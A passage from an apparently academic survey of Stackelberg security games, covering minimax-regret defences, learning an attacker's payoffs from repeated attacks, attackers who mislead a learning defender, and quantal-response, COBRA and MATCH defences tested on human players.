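
| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender's payoff, covered | −6 | 5 | 3 |
| Defender's payoff, uncovered | −7 | −6 | −5 |
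| Maximin coverage | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Minimax-regret coverage | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.22 |

Maximin keeps the guard at target 1, where protection hardly helps. If the attacker only wants target 2, the defender gets −6 when she could have had 5, a regret of 11. The minimax-regret coverage reduces her largest regret to 6.2 and lowers her worst payoff only from −6 to −6.66, so this example strongly favors minimizing regret.

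The running example is less one-sided. Suppose there are three possible attackers and each strikes only one target, whatever the coverage. If the defender knew which one she faced, she would keep the guard at his target and get 1, 2 or 3. Her regrets are therefore $1-c_1$, $2(1-c_2)$ and $3(1-c_3)$. Even with no coverage at target 1, her regret there is only 1. She divides the guard between the other two so that

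$$2(1-c_2)=3(1-c_3), \qquad c_2+c_3=1,$$

which gives coverages of 0, 0.4 and 0.6 and a largest regret of 1.2.

This is nearly the reverse of the maximin coverages of 0.55, 0.27 and 0.18. Maximin makes her payoffs equal, so the target where success is worth least needs the most coverage. Minimax regret limits her shortfall from the best she could have done, which would be largest if she left target 3 uncovered, but it gives her nothing if the attack comes at target 1. If all three attackers were equally likely, she would keep the guard at target 3 all the time, with a regret of 2 if the attack came at target 2.

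Unlike equal probabilities, regret gives the same coverages however the defender divides up the possibilities. They do not change if she lists four groups that would strike target 1 rather than one group. Nor do they change if she allows for an attacker who would strike only the fourth target, where she has just 0.1 to gain. But regret has the opposite weakness to maximin. If stopping an attack at the fourth target were worth 30, she would keep the guard there 91 per cent of the time, however unlikely that attack was.

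Other researchers have used regret where the defender can list the possibilities. In *Optimizing Sensor Allocation Against Attackers With Uncertain Intentions*, Ma, Han and colleagues (2023) place sensors against an intruder who moves through a system in stages and has one of a finite number of goals. In *A Stackelberg Model for Hybridization in Cryptography*, Kouam, Rass and colleagues (2026) help an organisation choose among encryption methods when it doesn't know the attacker's budget. Planning for the worst payoff in that case would tend to mean planning only for the richest attacker.

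### Computing regret, and what to find out first

Minimising regret is harder than maximising a guarantee because it requires comparing the defender's coverage with the best coverage for each possible set of attacker payoffs, and there are infinitely many sets. Nguyen and colleagues start with a sample of these sets and find the coverage with the lowest maximum regret over the sample. They then search the full ranges for the payoffs that give this coverage the most regret, add them to the sample and repeat. The coverage's maximum regret over the sample is a lower bound on the lowest maximum regret achievable over the full ranges, and its maximum regret over the full ranges is an upper bound, so the search stops when the two bounds meet.

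In random games with 20 targets, nine rounds brought the solution within 5 per cent of the best possible. Games with 50 targets took about ten minutes. The program reaches that speed by estimating the largest regret, and its estimates were at most about 1 per cent below those of slower solvers.

If the largest regret is still too high to accept, the defender needs better information. Nguyen and colleagues suppose she can ask an expert whether the attacker's reward and penalty at a target are above the midpoints of their ranges. Each answer halves both ranges. Narrowing a range that does not affect her decision wastes money, so they choose the question that should reduce her largest regret the most.

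One way to choose which target to ask about is to calculate, for each target, the average reduction in regret over the four possible answers. This worked best in games with five targets but was too slow for games with 20. A faster, optimistic method is to find the payoffs that currently cause the largest regret and assume the answer will rule them out. With 20 targets, this method reduced regret much faster than asking about targets at random.

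In the running example, the defender gains most from learning target 3's value to the attacker. With possible errors of 10 per cent, learning that this value is exactly 1 raises her guarantee from 0.74 to 0.87. Learning the exact value of target 1 or target 2 instead raises it only to 0.79. Target 3 matters most because she wants the attacker to choose it, and she has to compare its value with both of the others.

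In *Making the most of Our Regrets*, Nguyen, Delle Fave and colleagues extend the method to wildlife parks, where the defender is also unsure of her own payoffs because rangers have counted the animals in only part of the park. She can regret her coverage even if the poachers' payoffs are exactly opposed to hers, because neither side's values are certain. If the poachers respond perfectly, a specialised version of the method solves games with 800 targets in under a minute.

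The park can send a drone to count animals, and each flight covers several neighbouring cells. In simulations with 25 cells and five flights, choosing paths through the cells that contributed most to regret worked much better than choosing at random. Using data from Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda, the researchers also found that their patrols had a much lower largest regret than the rangers' real ones. But this comparison was made within the model, and the rangers had not been trying to minimise regret, so it is not evidence that the new patrols would stop more poaching.

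### Tailoring with a floor

A defender with a good guess about the attacker may not want to treat every value in a range alike. She can tailor her coverage to the guess, but refuse any coverage that could leave her with less than some floor $f$:

$$\max_c\ U_d(\hat t(c),c) \qquad\text{subject to}\qquad U_d(t,c)\ge f\ \text{ for every target } t.$$

In the running example, suppose the defender guesses that the attacker values all the targets equally. To guarantee herself a floor of 0.4 whatever he wants, she needs coverages of at least 0.4, 0.2 and 0.133 on targets 1, 2 and 3. She gives target 1 exactly 0.4 and divides the rest equally, so targets 2 and 3 get 0.3 each. If her guess is right, he is willing to attack target 3, and she gets $3\times0.3=0.9$.

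| Floor | Coverage of targets 1, 2, 3 | Payoff if the guess is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 (maximin) | 0.545, 0.273, 0.182 | 0.55 |
| 0.50 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.40 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.90 |
| 0.33 (tailored) | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 1 |

If the defender's guess about the attacker is right, each 0.01 she takes off her guaranteed payoff, or floor, adds 0.045 to her payoff between 6/11 and 0.5, but only 0.015 below 0.5. Suppose the guess is right with probability $q$, and that otherwise the attacker hits the target where she does worst. Her expected payoff is then highest with maximin if $q$ is below 0.18, with a floor of 0.5 if $q$ is between 0.18 and 0.4, and with the fully tailored defence if $q$ is higher.

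Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, developed this kind of compromise for poker, a zero-sum game. Their player chooses the best strategy on the assumption that her opponent follows her model of him with probability $p$ and otherwise plays whatever hurts her most. She plays an equilibrium strategy when $p$ is 0 and the best response to the model when $p$ is 1. They prove that for any $p$ above 0, no other strategy with at least as good a worst case does better against the model. Such a strategy would also do better against the opponent she assumes, so she would have chosen it instead.

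They tested the idea with programs for two-player Texas Hold'em, measuring winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand. A strategy tailored to a program called PsOpti4 beat it by 137 but lost to all seven other opponents, and averaged a loss of 129. The compromise strategy beat PsOpti4 by only 85, but it averaged a gain of 43 and its worst case was much better.

Three of the seven compromise strategies did worse than a cautious near-equilibrium strategy, which used no model of any opponent and averaged a gain of 56. The compromises did better when a program could switch between four of them during a match. That program won more than the near-equilibrium strategy against two unfamiliar programs from a poker competition, whereas switching between fully tailored strategies went badly.

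Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm later showed that in some repeated zero-sum games a player can exploit her opponent without lowering her overall guaranteed payoff, because she risks only what she has already gained from his mistakes. A defender who faces one major attack has no earlier gains to risk, so tailoring her defense to the attacker she expects lowers her guaranteed payoff.

### How the criteria compare

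The five defences give different coverages even in the running example. Suppose again that the attacker's values lie within 10 per cent of 1:

| Defence | Coverage of targets 1, 2, 3 | Payoff if all his values are 1 | Worst payoff within the ranges | Worst payoff against any attacker | Largest regret within the ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
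| Tailored with a floor of 0.4 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Minimax regret | 0.408, 0.316, 0.276 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Best guarantee within the ranges | 0.384, 0.370, 0.247 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Maximin | 0.545, 0.273, 0.182 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.71 |

Minimax regret is a good compromise here. It is less extreme than with the three single-target attackers because these attackers respond to coverage, so the defender has to protect target 1 to keep them away. If she trusts the ranges, the best guarantee within them is the safer choice. If the ranges are wrong, she may get only 0.38, because she relied on them when she gave up protection at target 1. A floor guarantees less but holds whatever the attacker wants.

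The defender has to choose how wide to make the ranges. Ben-Gad, Ben-Haim and Peled (2019), in *Allocating Security Expenditures under Knightian Uncertainty*, study defence spending with a method that avoids this choice. The planner decides what result would be good enough, then looks for the plan that can tolerate the largest errors in her estimates and still achieve it. In the running example, a defender who needs a result of 0.9 can allow for errors of only 3.7 per cent in the attacker's values, but if 0.6 is enough, she can allow for 23 per cent. She still has to judge whether her estimates are that accurate, but she doesn't have to set a firm limit on their error before she starts.

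## Can a defender learn the attacker's payoffs from past attacks?

If the attacker strikes repeatedly, the defender can check her estimates of his payoffs against his choices. An attack on target $t$ under coverage $c$ shows that no other target was more attractive to him at the time:

$$U_a(t,c)\ge U_a(s,c)\quad\text{for every other target } s.$$

Suppose the attacker in the running example gets $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ for succeeding at targets 1, 2 and 3, and 0 if the guard stops him. If he attacks target 3 when the coverages are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, then $0.9\,w_3$ is at least $0.5\,w_1$ and at least $0.6\,w_2$. Target 1 is therefore worth at most 1.8 times as much to him as target 3, and target 2 at most 1.5 times as much.

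The defender learns faster if she chooses her coverage as a test. Suppose he gets 1.1 from a success at target 1 and 1 elsewhere, the case in which equal coverage brings her only 1/3. To compare targets 1 and 3, she keeps the guard at target 2 half the time, so that he stays away from it, and varies how she splits the other half:

| Coverage of targets 1, 2, 3 | Target he attacks | What she learns about $w_1/w_3$ |
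|---|---|---|
| 0.250, 0.5, 0.250 | 1 | At least 1 |
| 0.375, 0.5, 0.125 | 3 | At most 1.40 |
| 0.313, 0.5, 0.188 | 3 | At most 1.18 |
| 0.281, 0.5, 0.219 | 1 | At least 1.09 |

This is a binary search. Each attack halves the range of coverages at which the attacker might switch between the two targets, so ten more attacks would narrow it about a thousandfold. A second search would compare targets 2 and 3.

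She gets about 1.47 in total from the four attacks, compared with 2.18 under the maximin defence. Once she knows his payoffs, she can get 0.94 from each attack instead of 0.55, so two later attacks make up the difference.

### How many attacks does it take?

*Learning and Approximating the Optimal Strategy to Commit To* (Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala, 2009) extended this idea to commitment games in general. If the leader knows the boundaries at which the follower's best reply changes, she can calculate her best commitment.

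To find the boundaries, the leader first tries random commitments until she has seen every reply whose region is not tiny. For each reply, she keeps an overestimate of its region, which at first includes every commitment. If two overestimates overlap, she tries a commitment in the overlap. She then searches along the line between that commitment and one that drew a different reply to find a point on a boundary. More searches near that point give her enough points to work out the whole boundary. She stops when no overestimates overlap.

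If the leader has $d$ actions and the follower has $k$, the number of observations she needs is at most proportional to

$$\frac{k\log k}{\varepsilon}+d\,k^2L,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the share of all commitments taken up by the smallest region she cares about, and $L$ is the number of digits of precision she needs. This is manageable in a small game, but in a security game every possible assignment of guards counts as a separate action. If each of 20 guards can protect one of two targets, $d$ is more than a million.

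In *Learning Optimal Commitment to Overcome Insecurity*, Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia (2014) avoided this problem by searching over coverages, which need only one number per target. To find the best coverage that leads to an attack on target $t$, the defender only has to be able to test whether a given coverage does so, which she can do by using it and watching. The method doesn't try to work out the attacker's payoffs or the boundaries of the regions. Adam Tauman Kalai and Santosh Vempala had already shown how to optimise over an unknown region with such yes-or-no tests, using a random walk that gradually settles near the best point.

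The random walk needs a starting point in each region, and random trials might never hit a small one. Blum and colleagues therefore start with the targets that the attacker has already attacked, find the best coverage for those, and leave the other targets almost unguarded. If the attacker then attacks a new target, they have a starting point in its region and repeat the calculation. If he doesn't, the defender gains nothing by guarding the other targets, because the attacker ignores them even when they are barely guarded.

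With $n$ targets, the method comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible payoff with probability $1-\delta$ after a number of attacks proportional to

$$n^{6.5}\left(\log\frac{n}{\varepsilon\delta}+L\right).$$

Here $L$ measures how many digits it takes to write down the payoffs. The result also requires that whenever the defender can make a target the attacker's favourite, she can do so with a small margin. If the attacker would choose the target she prefers only under one exact coverage, she could search forever without finding that coverage.

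In *Learning Optimal Strategies to Commit To* (2019), Peng, Shen and colleagues reduced the number of attacks needed for security games to about $n^3L$. With ten targets, this lowers the factor that depends on $n$ from $n^{6.5}$, about 3.2 million, to $n^3$, which is 1,000. They also proved that in commitment games generally, the number of observations needed can grow exponentially with the number of actions.

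Their method assumes that an indifferent follower chooses whichever reply the method needs. Bacchiocchi, Bollini and colleagues (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Stackelberg Games*, showed that the method can fail even when all its assumptions hold. It can also need exponentially many observations if the leader tests commitments with too many decimal places. Their paper gives a method for general games that avoids these problems. The figure of $n^3L$ for security games comes from an extension of the older method, so it may depend on the same assumptions.

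### Smugglers, poachers and terrorists

These numbers are upper limits for the hardest games, and a defender may need far fewer attacks. But even a few dozen attacks are more than any government would accept from terrorists. Blum and colleagues call the approach questionable against a terrorist but perfectly reasonable for routine operations against an attacker such as a smuggler. A smuggler crosses the border repeatedly, each crossing does limited harm, and the border police can change their patrols between crossings. Poaching and illegal fishing are similar. The attacker also needs time to observe each new coverage, so a defender who changes it every day may learn only how the attacker responds to earlier patrols.

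Learning can lose the defender more than it gains, even if attacks are frequent. *Learning to Play Stackelberg Security Games*, a survey chapter by the same three researchers, describes a game with two targets, one guard and two possible attackers. One attacker gets 2 from a success at target 1 and 1 from a success at target 2, while the other gets 1 from either. If the guard covers target 1 with probability 3/5 and target 2 with probability 2/5, a single attack reveals which attacker the defender faces, because the first would choose target 1 and the second would choose target 2.

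Suppose, however, that the defender loses 1,000 from a successful attack on target 1 and 1 from a successful attack on target 2, that each attacker is equally likely, and that she expects 100 attacks. The test has an even chance of drawing an attack on target 1, which would succeed with probability 2/5, so she loses about 200 on average by running it. If she instead covers target 1 two thirds of the time, both attackers choose target 2 under the tie rule and she loses 2/3 per attack. If she knew that she faced the second attacker, she could reduce this loss to 1/2, but that would save her only about 8 on average over the remaining 99 attacks, so she should never run the test.

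Marecki, Tesauro and Segal developed a method that weighs what the defender loses by running a test against what she gains from it later. She starts with probabilities for the possible attackers and simulates many sequences of attacks, drawing an attacker at random for each. She then chooses the coverage that leads to the best average total payoff. In the example, she would find that she should not run the test.

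### Changing attackers

A border post or a wildlife park may face many different attackers, and what the defender learns about one may be wrong for the next. *Commitment Without Regrets* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2015) presents a method for this situation. In its model, the defender knows a list of $k$ attacker types but not which of them will come, how often or in what order, and the order can be the worst possible one for the defender.

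Regret has a slightly different meaning here. It is the defender's total shortfall over all $T$ attacks, compared with the best single coverage she could have chosen if she had known in advance how often each type would attack. In symbols, if the attacker in round $r$ responds to coverage $c$ by attacking $t_r(c)$, her regret is

$$\max_c\sum_{r=1}^{T}U_d(t_r(c),c)\;-\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{r=1}^{T}U_d(t_r(c_r),c_r)\right],$$

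where $c_r$ is the coverage she actually used. The comparison keeps the sequence of attackers fixed, not the sequence of targets, because a different coverage would have led some of them to attack elsewhere. A method is "no-regret" if the average shortfall per attack goes to zero as $T$ grows.

For example, suppose the three earlier attackers, who each value a favourite target twice as much as the others, attack equally often. A defender who uses the same coverage every time can average at most 5/6. A no-regret defender approaches this average without knowing how often each type attacks. She could average 1.2 if she knew before each attack which type was coming, but no-regret learning does not guarantee that much.

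The maximin defence is a single coverage, so the best single coverage in hindsight does at least as well. A no-regret defender's average payoff is therefore at least the maximin value, minus a shortfall that shrinks towards zero over time, whatever the sequence of attackers. She may do much worse than maximin early on.

The method first reduces the infinitely many coverages to a finite list. It divides them into regions where every attacker type's favourite target stays the same, and lists the corners of those regions, or points very close to them. The defender gives each point on the list a weight and draws her next coverage at random in proportion to the weights. If she finds out which type attacked, she can calculate how every point would have done against him, and she reduces the weights of those that would have done badly. The attacker sees the coverage she has drawn, but not the probabilities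 she used to draw it.

If she sees only which target he attacked, she can't make this calculation directly. She therefore divides the attacks into blocks and uses test coverages in a few randomly chosen rounds of each block. The responses to $k$ well-chosen tests are enough for her to estimate how often each type attacks. She has to watch only one target in each test, which helps if drones or rangers can look for signs of poaching in only a few places.

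With the defender's payoffs scaled to lie between −1 and 1, Balcan and colleagues prove that her total regret is at most proportional to

$$\sqrt{T\,n^2k\log(nk)}\quad\text{or}\quad T^{2/3}\,nk\,\log^{1/3}(nk).$$

If the defender learns each attacker's type, the first figure applies, and she needs four times as many attacks to halve her average regret. If she sees only the target, the second figure applies, and she needs eight times as many.

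### Can she do without a list of attackers?

The defender still has to know the payoffs of every type on her list, and Balcan and colleagues show that she can't get around this by listing every conceivable attacker. In their example, one guard protects three targets, and the defender loses 1 from any attack on target 1 or 3 but nothing from an attack on target 2. The first attacker chooses target 2 only if the coverage of target 1 lies in one particular half of its range. The next chooses target 2 only if the coverage lies in one particular half of that half, and so on. The defender can do no better than guess which half comes next, so she loses 1/2 per attack on average, even though a fixed coverage that lies in all the intervals would have avoided every loss.

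A defender has better prospects if attackers arrive at random from a fixed population instead of in the worst possible order. Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types*, study a leader who knows neither the follower types' payoffs nor their frequencies. If she finds out after each round which type she faced, she can keep her regret roughly proportional to $\sqrt{T}$. To do this, she ignores rare types at first, learns how the common ones respond, drops the commitments that look clearly worse than the best, and repeats these steps with a stricter standard.

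If the defender sees only the attacker's action, she may learn almost nothing for a very long time. Bollini and colleagues construct games in which she gains something only within one tiny region of commitments, and every commitment outside it draws the same responses. With payoffs stored as 32-bit numbers, her regret can reach the order of $2^{64}$, or about 18 billion billion. Identifying the people behind an attack can therefore be far more useful than recording where it happened.

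A defender doesn't need a list if she accepts a different comparison. In *Playing Repeated Security Games with No Prior Knowledge*, Xu, Tran-Thanh and Jennings (2016) assume that she doesn't know even her own payoffs in advance, since the value of a patrol area may depend on which animals turn up that day. She sees only what happens at the targets she guards. The attacker may learn from past patrols and behave irrationally, but he can't see where the guards are in the current round.

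The method estimates how much a guard would have achieved at each target so far, adds random noise to each estimate and sends the guards to the targets with the highest totals. It also sometimes sends them at random, so that no target goes unexamined for long. The defender's regret is again at most proportional to $\sqrt{T}$, but it is now measured against the best fixed assignment of guards for the attacks that actually happened.

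This comparison ignores how the attacker would have responded to a different assignment. If he had attacked target 3 every time in the running example, the best assignment in hindsight would be to keep the guard there, for a payoff of 3 per attack. But a guard who never left would have driven him elsewhere. The guarantee is still useful because, however he spreads his attacks, some fixed position for the guard would have averaged at least 6/11. The defender's average payoff therefore approaches her maximin value or better, without her having to calculate that value.

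Some researchers have added information to the game that both sides see before each round, such as the weather. Harris, Wu and Balcan (2024), in *Regret Minimization in Stackelberg Games with Side Information*, proved that no-regret learning is then impossible if an adversary chooses both this information and the followers, but possible if either is random. In *Nearly-Optimal Bandit Learning in Stackelberg Games with Side Information* (2025), Balcan, Bernasconi and colleagues improved the regret bound over $T$ rounds for a leader with limited feedback from about $T^{2/3}$ to about $T^{1/2}$. Over a million rounds, this lowers the bound from about 10,000 to about 1,000, ignoring other factors.

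### An attacker who knows he is being studied

A defender who learns from attacks gives the attacker a reason to mislead her. Letchford and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that a new attacker with the same payoffs arrives each round, or that the attacker thinks only about the current round. But a smuggling ring that expects to use the same border for years might accept a few bad crossings to make the police patrol the wrong places.

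*Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) works out how an attacker should behave to mislead a defender who is learning his payoffs. In one example, the defender has one guard for two targets, A and B, and loses 1 if an attack on either succeeds. The attacker gets 3 if he succeeds at A and 1 if he succeeds at B. If he responds honestly, the defender learns to cover A three quarters of the time. He attacks A and gets 3/4 on average, while she loses 1/4. If he instead behaves as if both targets were worth 1 to him, she covers them equally. He still attacks A, but now gets 3/2 on average, and she loses 1/2.

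Here the attacker imitates one who is exactly opposed to the defender. Gan and colleagues prove more generally that, when guards can cover single targets freely, the attacker can always do as well as possible by imitating someone against whom the defender's best coverage is her maximin defence. If that defence gives every target some coverage but none full coverage, every optimal imitation leads her to choose it. She could have worked out this defence from her own payoffs without observing any attacks.

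Whichever type of attacker the real attacker imitates, the defender tailors her coverage to that type and expects at least her maximin value from the attack. The target he attacks therefore has at least as much coverage as it would under the maximin defence. So he can never do better than attack his favourite target under that defence, and he can achieve exactly that by imitating an attacker whose payoffs are opposed to the defender's.

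In the running example, an honest attacker leads the defender to equal coverage. If he imitates an opposed attacker, whose payoffs are hers with the sign reversed, he leads her to the maximin defence:

| | Coverage she learns | Target he attacks | His payoff | Her payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Imitates an opposed attacker | 6/11, 3/11, 2/11 | 3 | 9/11 | 6/11 |

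The imitator's later behaviour does not reveal that he is imitating. Under the maximin coverages, a genuinely opposed attacker would expect −6/11 at every target, so he could reasonably attack target 3 every time. The imitator prefers target 3, so he can follow his own interests and still look like an opposed attacker.

The imitator may have to accept lower payoffs while the defender is still learning. If she tests coverages of 0.4, 0.25 and 0.35, an opposed attacker would choose target 1, where she does worst. The imitator must also choose target 1 and expect 0.6, although he could expect 0.75 at target 2. But once she settles on the maximin defence, the deception gains him about 0.15 more from every attack, so a single attack makes up for this loss. Gan and colleagues ignore losses during the learning period because they assume that the learned coverage stays in place for a long time.

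They also assume that the attacker keeps acting as if he had the same false payoffs. If he does, the defender still gets at least her maximin value, so learning doesn't help her but does her little harm. An attacker who plans one decisive attack has no reason to stay consistent. He could act for months as if he valued the targets almost equally, with a slight preference for target 3, wait until she covered them almost equally, and then attack target 1, where she would get only about 1/3.

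Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, treat misleading replies from followers who plan ahead as errors and use learning methods that still work if the errors are limited. For games with finitely many actions, they adapt the technique of testing which commitments lead to which reply so that it tolerates some wrong answers. This helps against an attacker who will give up only a little now to gain later. It would be less useful against the imitator in the running example, who quickly recovers what he gives up.

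### Committing to a policy

The deception works because the defender always uses the coverage that would be best against the attacker she thinks she faces. She can remove the benefit of deceiving her by changing that coverage slightly. In the running example, suppose she covers target 1 a little less than 6/11 of the time whenever the attacker appears to be opposed. A truly opposed attacker would then strictly prefer target 1, so the imitator has to attack there too or reveal that he is not opposed. Attacking there gets him only about 5/11, less than the 2/3 he would get by being honest.

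Gan and colleagues generalise this into a policy, which states in advance what coverage the defender will use for each type of attacker she might identify and which target she will steer him towards. The attacker knows the policy and chooses which type to imitate. This is still a commitment game, but the defender commits to a rule for using what she learns instead of to a single coverage.

If the attacker in the running example must be either opposed to the defender or indifferent among the targets, the defender can solve the problem with a simple policy. If he appears indifferent, she uses nearly equal coverage, with slightly less at target 3, and if he appears opposed, she uses the adjusted maximin coverage. An indifferent attacker is then better off being honest, and she gets almost 1 from him instead of 6/11. An opposed attacker has no reason to pretend to be indifferent, because he would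 have to attack target 3 and expect about −1 instead of −6/11.

A longer list of types gives the attacker more types to imitate and makes the best policy harder to find. Gan and colleagues judge a policy by its efficiency. For each type, they divide the defender's payoff by what she would get if the attacker were honest, and the policy's efficiency is the smallest of these ratios. They don't judge it by her worst payoff because no policy can get her more than the maximin value against an attacker whose interests are directly opposed to hers, so many good and bad policies would receive the same score. For a finite list of types, they give a fast method for finding the most efficient policy, and under this policy every type does best by being honest.

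They also suggest a simpler rule for a defender who has no complete list of attacker types. She uses the coverage she has learned, but randomly chooses which of the apparently tied targets to steer the attacker towards, favouring those that are better for her. This makes no difference to an honest attacker, since the tied targets are equally good for him, but an attacker who is imitating another type's payoffs may have to attack a target that is worse for him.

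In random games with 100 attacker types, the defender lost very little by ignoring the deception, and most of the policies performed about equally well. When Gan and colleagues added an attacker type whose payoffs were exactly opposed to the defender's, ignoring the deception sharply reduced her efficiency, while the best policy sometimes recovered nearly everything she would have got from an honest attacker. The simpler rule usually performed somewhere in between. A defender who can rule out an opposed attacker on other evidence therefore has much less to fear from imitation, but in security such an attacker is often the most plausible type.

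## Do models of the attacker beat robust defences against real people?

Even a defender who knows an attacker's payoffs exactly can be wrong about where the attacker will strike, because people do not always choose the best target. Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013), in *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*, ran an online game in which each participant attacked one of eight gates. Participants saw the reward for success at each gate, the penalty for meeting a guard and the probability that a guard was there, and they earned money for their points. On average, about 67 per cent of them did not choose the gate that a perfectly rational attacker would have chosen.

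A defender can deal with this by using a model of how people choose to predict attack probabilities, then planning for them. Alternatively, she can make no prediction and limit how much she can lose from an attacker's mistakes. Researchers have compared the two approaches in experiments since 2010, and each has done better in some of them.

### Predicting the choice

The main model is quantal response, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced to game theory in 1995. The attacker is more likely to choose a better target but may choose any of them. The probability that he attacks target $t$ is

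$$q_t(c)=\frac{e^{\lambda U_a(t,c)}}{\sum_s e^{\lambda U_a(s,c)}},$$

and the defender chooses the coverage that maximises $\sum_t q_t(c)\,U_d(t,c)$. If $\lambda$ is 0, he picks a target at random, and so ignores the defences altogether. As $\lambda$ grows, his choice approaches the best response.

In the running example, suppose the attacker values all targets equally and the defender uses the earlier coverages of 0.36, 0.36 and 0.28. The more mistakes he makes, the less she can expect:

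| $\lambda$ | Probability of attack on targets 1, 2, 3 | Defender's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.29, 0.29, 0.43 | 0.67 |
| 50 | 0.02, 0.02, 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Perfectly rational | 0, 0, 1 | 0.84 |

Under quantal response, the defender needs to know more about the attacker's payoffs than if the attacker were rational. Multiplying all the payoffs by 10 does not change a rational attacker's choice, but under quantal response it has the same effect as multiplying $\lambda$ by 10. In this model, an attacker with more at stake makes fewer mistakes, so the defender needs to know how large the payoffs are as well as how they compare with each other.

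### Limiting the damage

Pita, Jain and colleagues (2010), in *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games*, proposed a robust method called COBRA. It assumes that the attacker may choose any target whose expected payoff is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. Like the methods for payoff ranges, it then plans for whichever of these targets is worst for the defender:

$$\max_c\ \min_{t\in E(c)} U_d(t,c), \qquad E(c)=\{t:\ U_a(t,c')\ge \max_s U_a(s,c')-\varepsilon\}.$$

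Here $c'$ is the coverage that the attacker believes he faces. Psychologists have found that people with little information tend to treat all possibilities as equally likely, and are slow to give up this assumption as they learn more. COBRA therefore mixes the true coverage with equal coverage. With $k$ guards and $n$ targets,

$$c'_t=\alpha\,\frac{k}{n}+(1-\alpha)\,c_t,$$

where $\alpha$ is 1 for an attacker who has seen nothing and should be 0 for one who knows the coverage exactly. If $\alpha$ and $\varepsilon$ are both 0, COBRA gives the tailored defence. If $\varepsilon$ is large enough, it gives maximin.

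COBRA offers no protection against an attacker whose mistake is slightly larger than $\varepsilon$. MATCH, a method published in 2012, replaces this cut-off with a sliding limit. If the defender plans on a payoff of $\gamma$ from the attacker's best choice, she must also ensure that

$$\gamma-U_d(t,c)\ \le\ \beta\,\bigl[\max_s U_a(s,c)-U_a(t,c)\bigr]$$

for every target that is not permanently guarded. With $\beta=1$, a mistake by the attacker never costs her more than it costs him. With $\beta=0$, no mistake may cost her anything, which gives her the same guarantee as maximin. A very large $\beta$ leads back to the tailored defence.

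In the running example, with the attacker's payoffs as she supposes, the methods compare as follows:

| Defence | Coverage of targets 1, 2, 3 | Her payoff from an attack on 1, 2, 3 | Average under quantal response, $\lambda=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.33, 0.67, 1 | 0.67 |
| Quantal response, $\lambda=5$ | 0.37, 0.33, 0.30 | 0.37, 0.66, 0.90 | 0.67 |
| COBRA, $\alpha=0$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ | 0.37, 0.37, 0.27 | 0.37, 0.73, 0.80 | 0.66 |
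| MATCH, $\beta=1$ | 0.46, 0.31, 0.23 | 0.46, 0.62, 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Maximin | 0.55, 0.27, 0.18 | 0.55, 0.55, 0.55 | 0.55 |

Under MATCH, an attacker who chooses target 1 instead of target 3 gives up 0.23, and the defender loses the same amount. The tailored defence does well on average in this game only because it happens to spread the guard evenly. In larger games it can leave some targets almost unguarded, and people sometimes attack those targets.

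### Students, pirates and the first comparisons

Pita, Jain and colleagues tested COBRA on 218 engineering students, who played 2,960 games. In each game, a student tried to steal treasure from behind one of eight doors, which stood for the terminals of Los Angeles airport. Pirates guarded three of the doors. Some students saw no earlier guard positions, some saw those from 5 or 20 rounds, and some saw the exact coverage of every door. The researchers compared COBRA with the tailored defence, maximin and equal coverage in four versions of the game with different payoffs.

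The tailored defence did worst where the attacker's mistakes could hurt the defender most. In the first game, it should have given the defender 0.39 against a rational attacker who knew the coverage. Only one participant in eight chose a door that gave her that much, and she averaged −2.19. Maximin guaranteed her −1.63, so she would have done better by ignoring the attacker's payoffs. With a version of COBRA, she averaged −0.33.

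In the third game, where mistakes were less harmful, the tailored defence averaged −1.5 when participants knew the coverage, significantly better than both maximin and the original versions of COBRA. Pita and colleagues then tried another value of $\alpha$ on 40 new participants, and COBRA averaged −1.35.

The fourth game was zero-sum, so the tailored and maximin defences were identical. COBRA still did significantly better than this shared defence when participants had seen only five rounds, because they tended to assume equal coverage and COBRA exploited this.

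The comparison somewhat favours COBRA. The researchers chose the first three games because small deviations from the attacker's best choice would hurt a defender who used the tailored defence. Intermediate values of $\alpha$ also often worked best even when participants knew the exact coverage, although the theory behind $\alpha$ implies that it should then be 0, so a defender could hardly have known the right value in advance.

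Quantal response soon did better. Yang and colleagues, who had published a first version of their work in 2011, compared ten defences in seven games, three of which came from the COBRA study. Between 80 and 91 people played against each defence in each game. They came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

The quantal-response defences gave the defender a significantly higher average payoff than maximin in all seven games, than the tailored defence in six, and than COBRA in five. But her payoff varied least from one participant to another under maximin, and her worst payoff was generally higher than under the other defences.

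One of the seven games showed the weakness of COBRA's cut-off. At one gate, the attacker could gain only 1 point, but the defender would lose 6 if the attack succeeded. COBRA left the gate unguarded because the attacker seemed certain to choose a better option, but about 10 per cent of participants chose that gate.

Ordinary quantal response can make a similar mistake. Yang and colleagues therefore tried a version in which the least protected target has extra appeal, and tested it in four more games with 80 participants. In two of the games, the target that ordinary quantal response protected least was one where the defender had much to lose, and there the new version did significantly better. In the other two, it made little difference.

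### MATCH against quantal response

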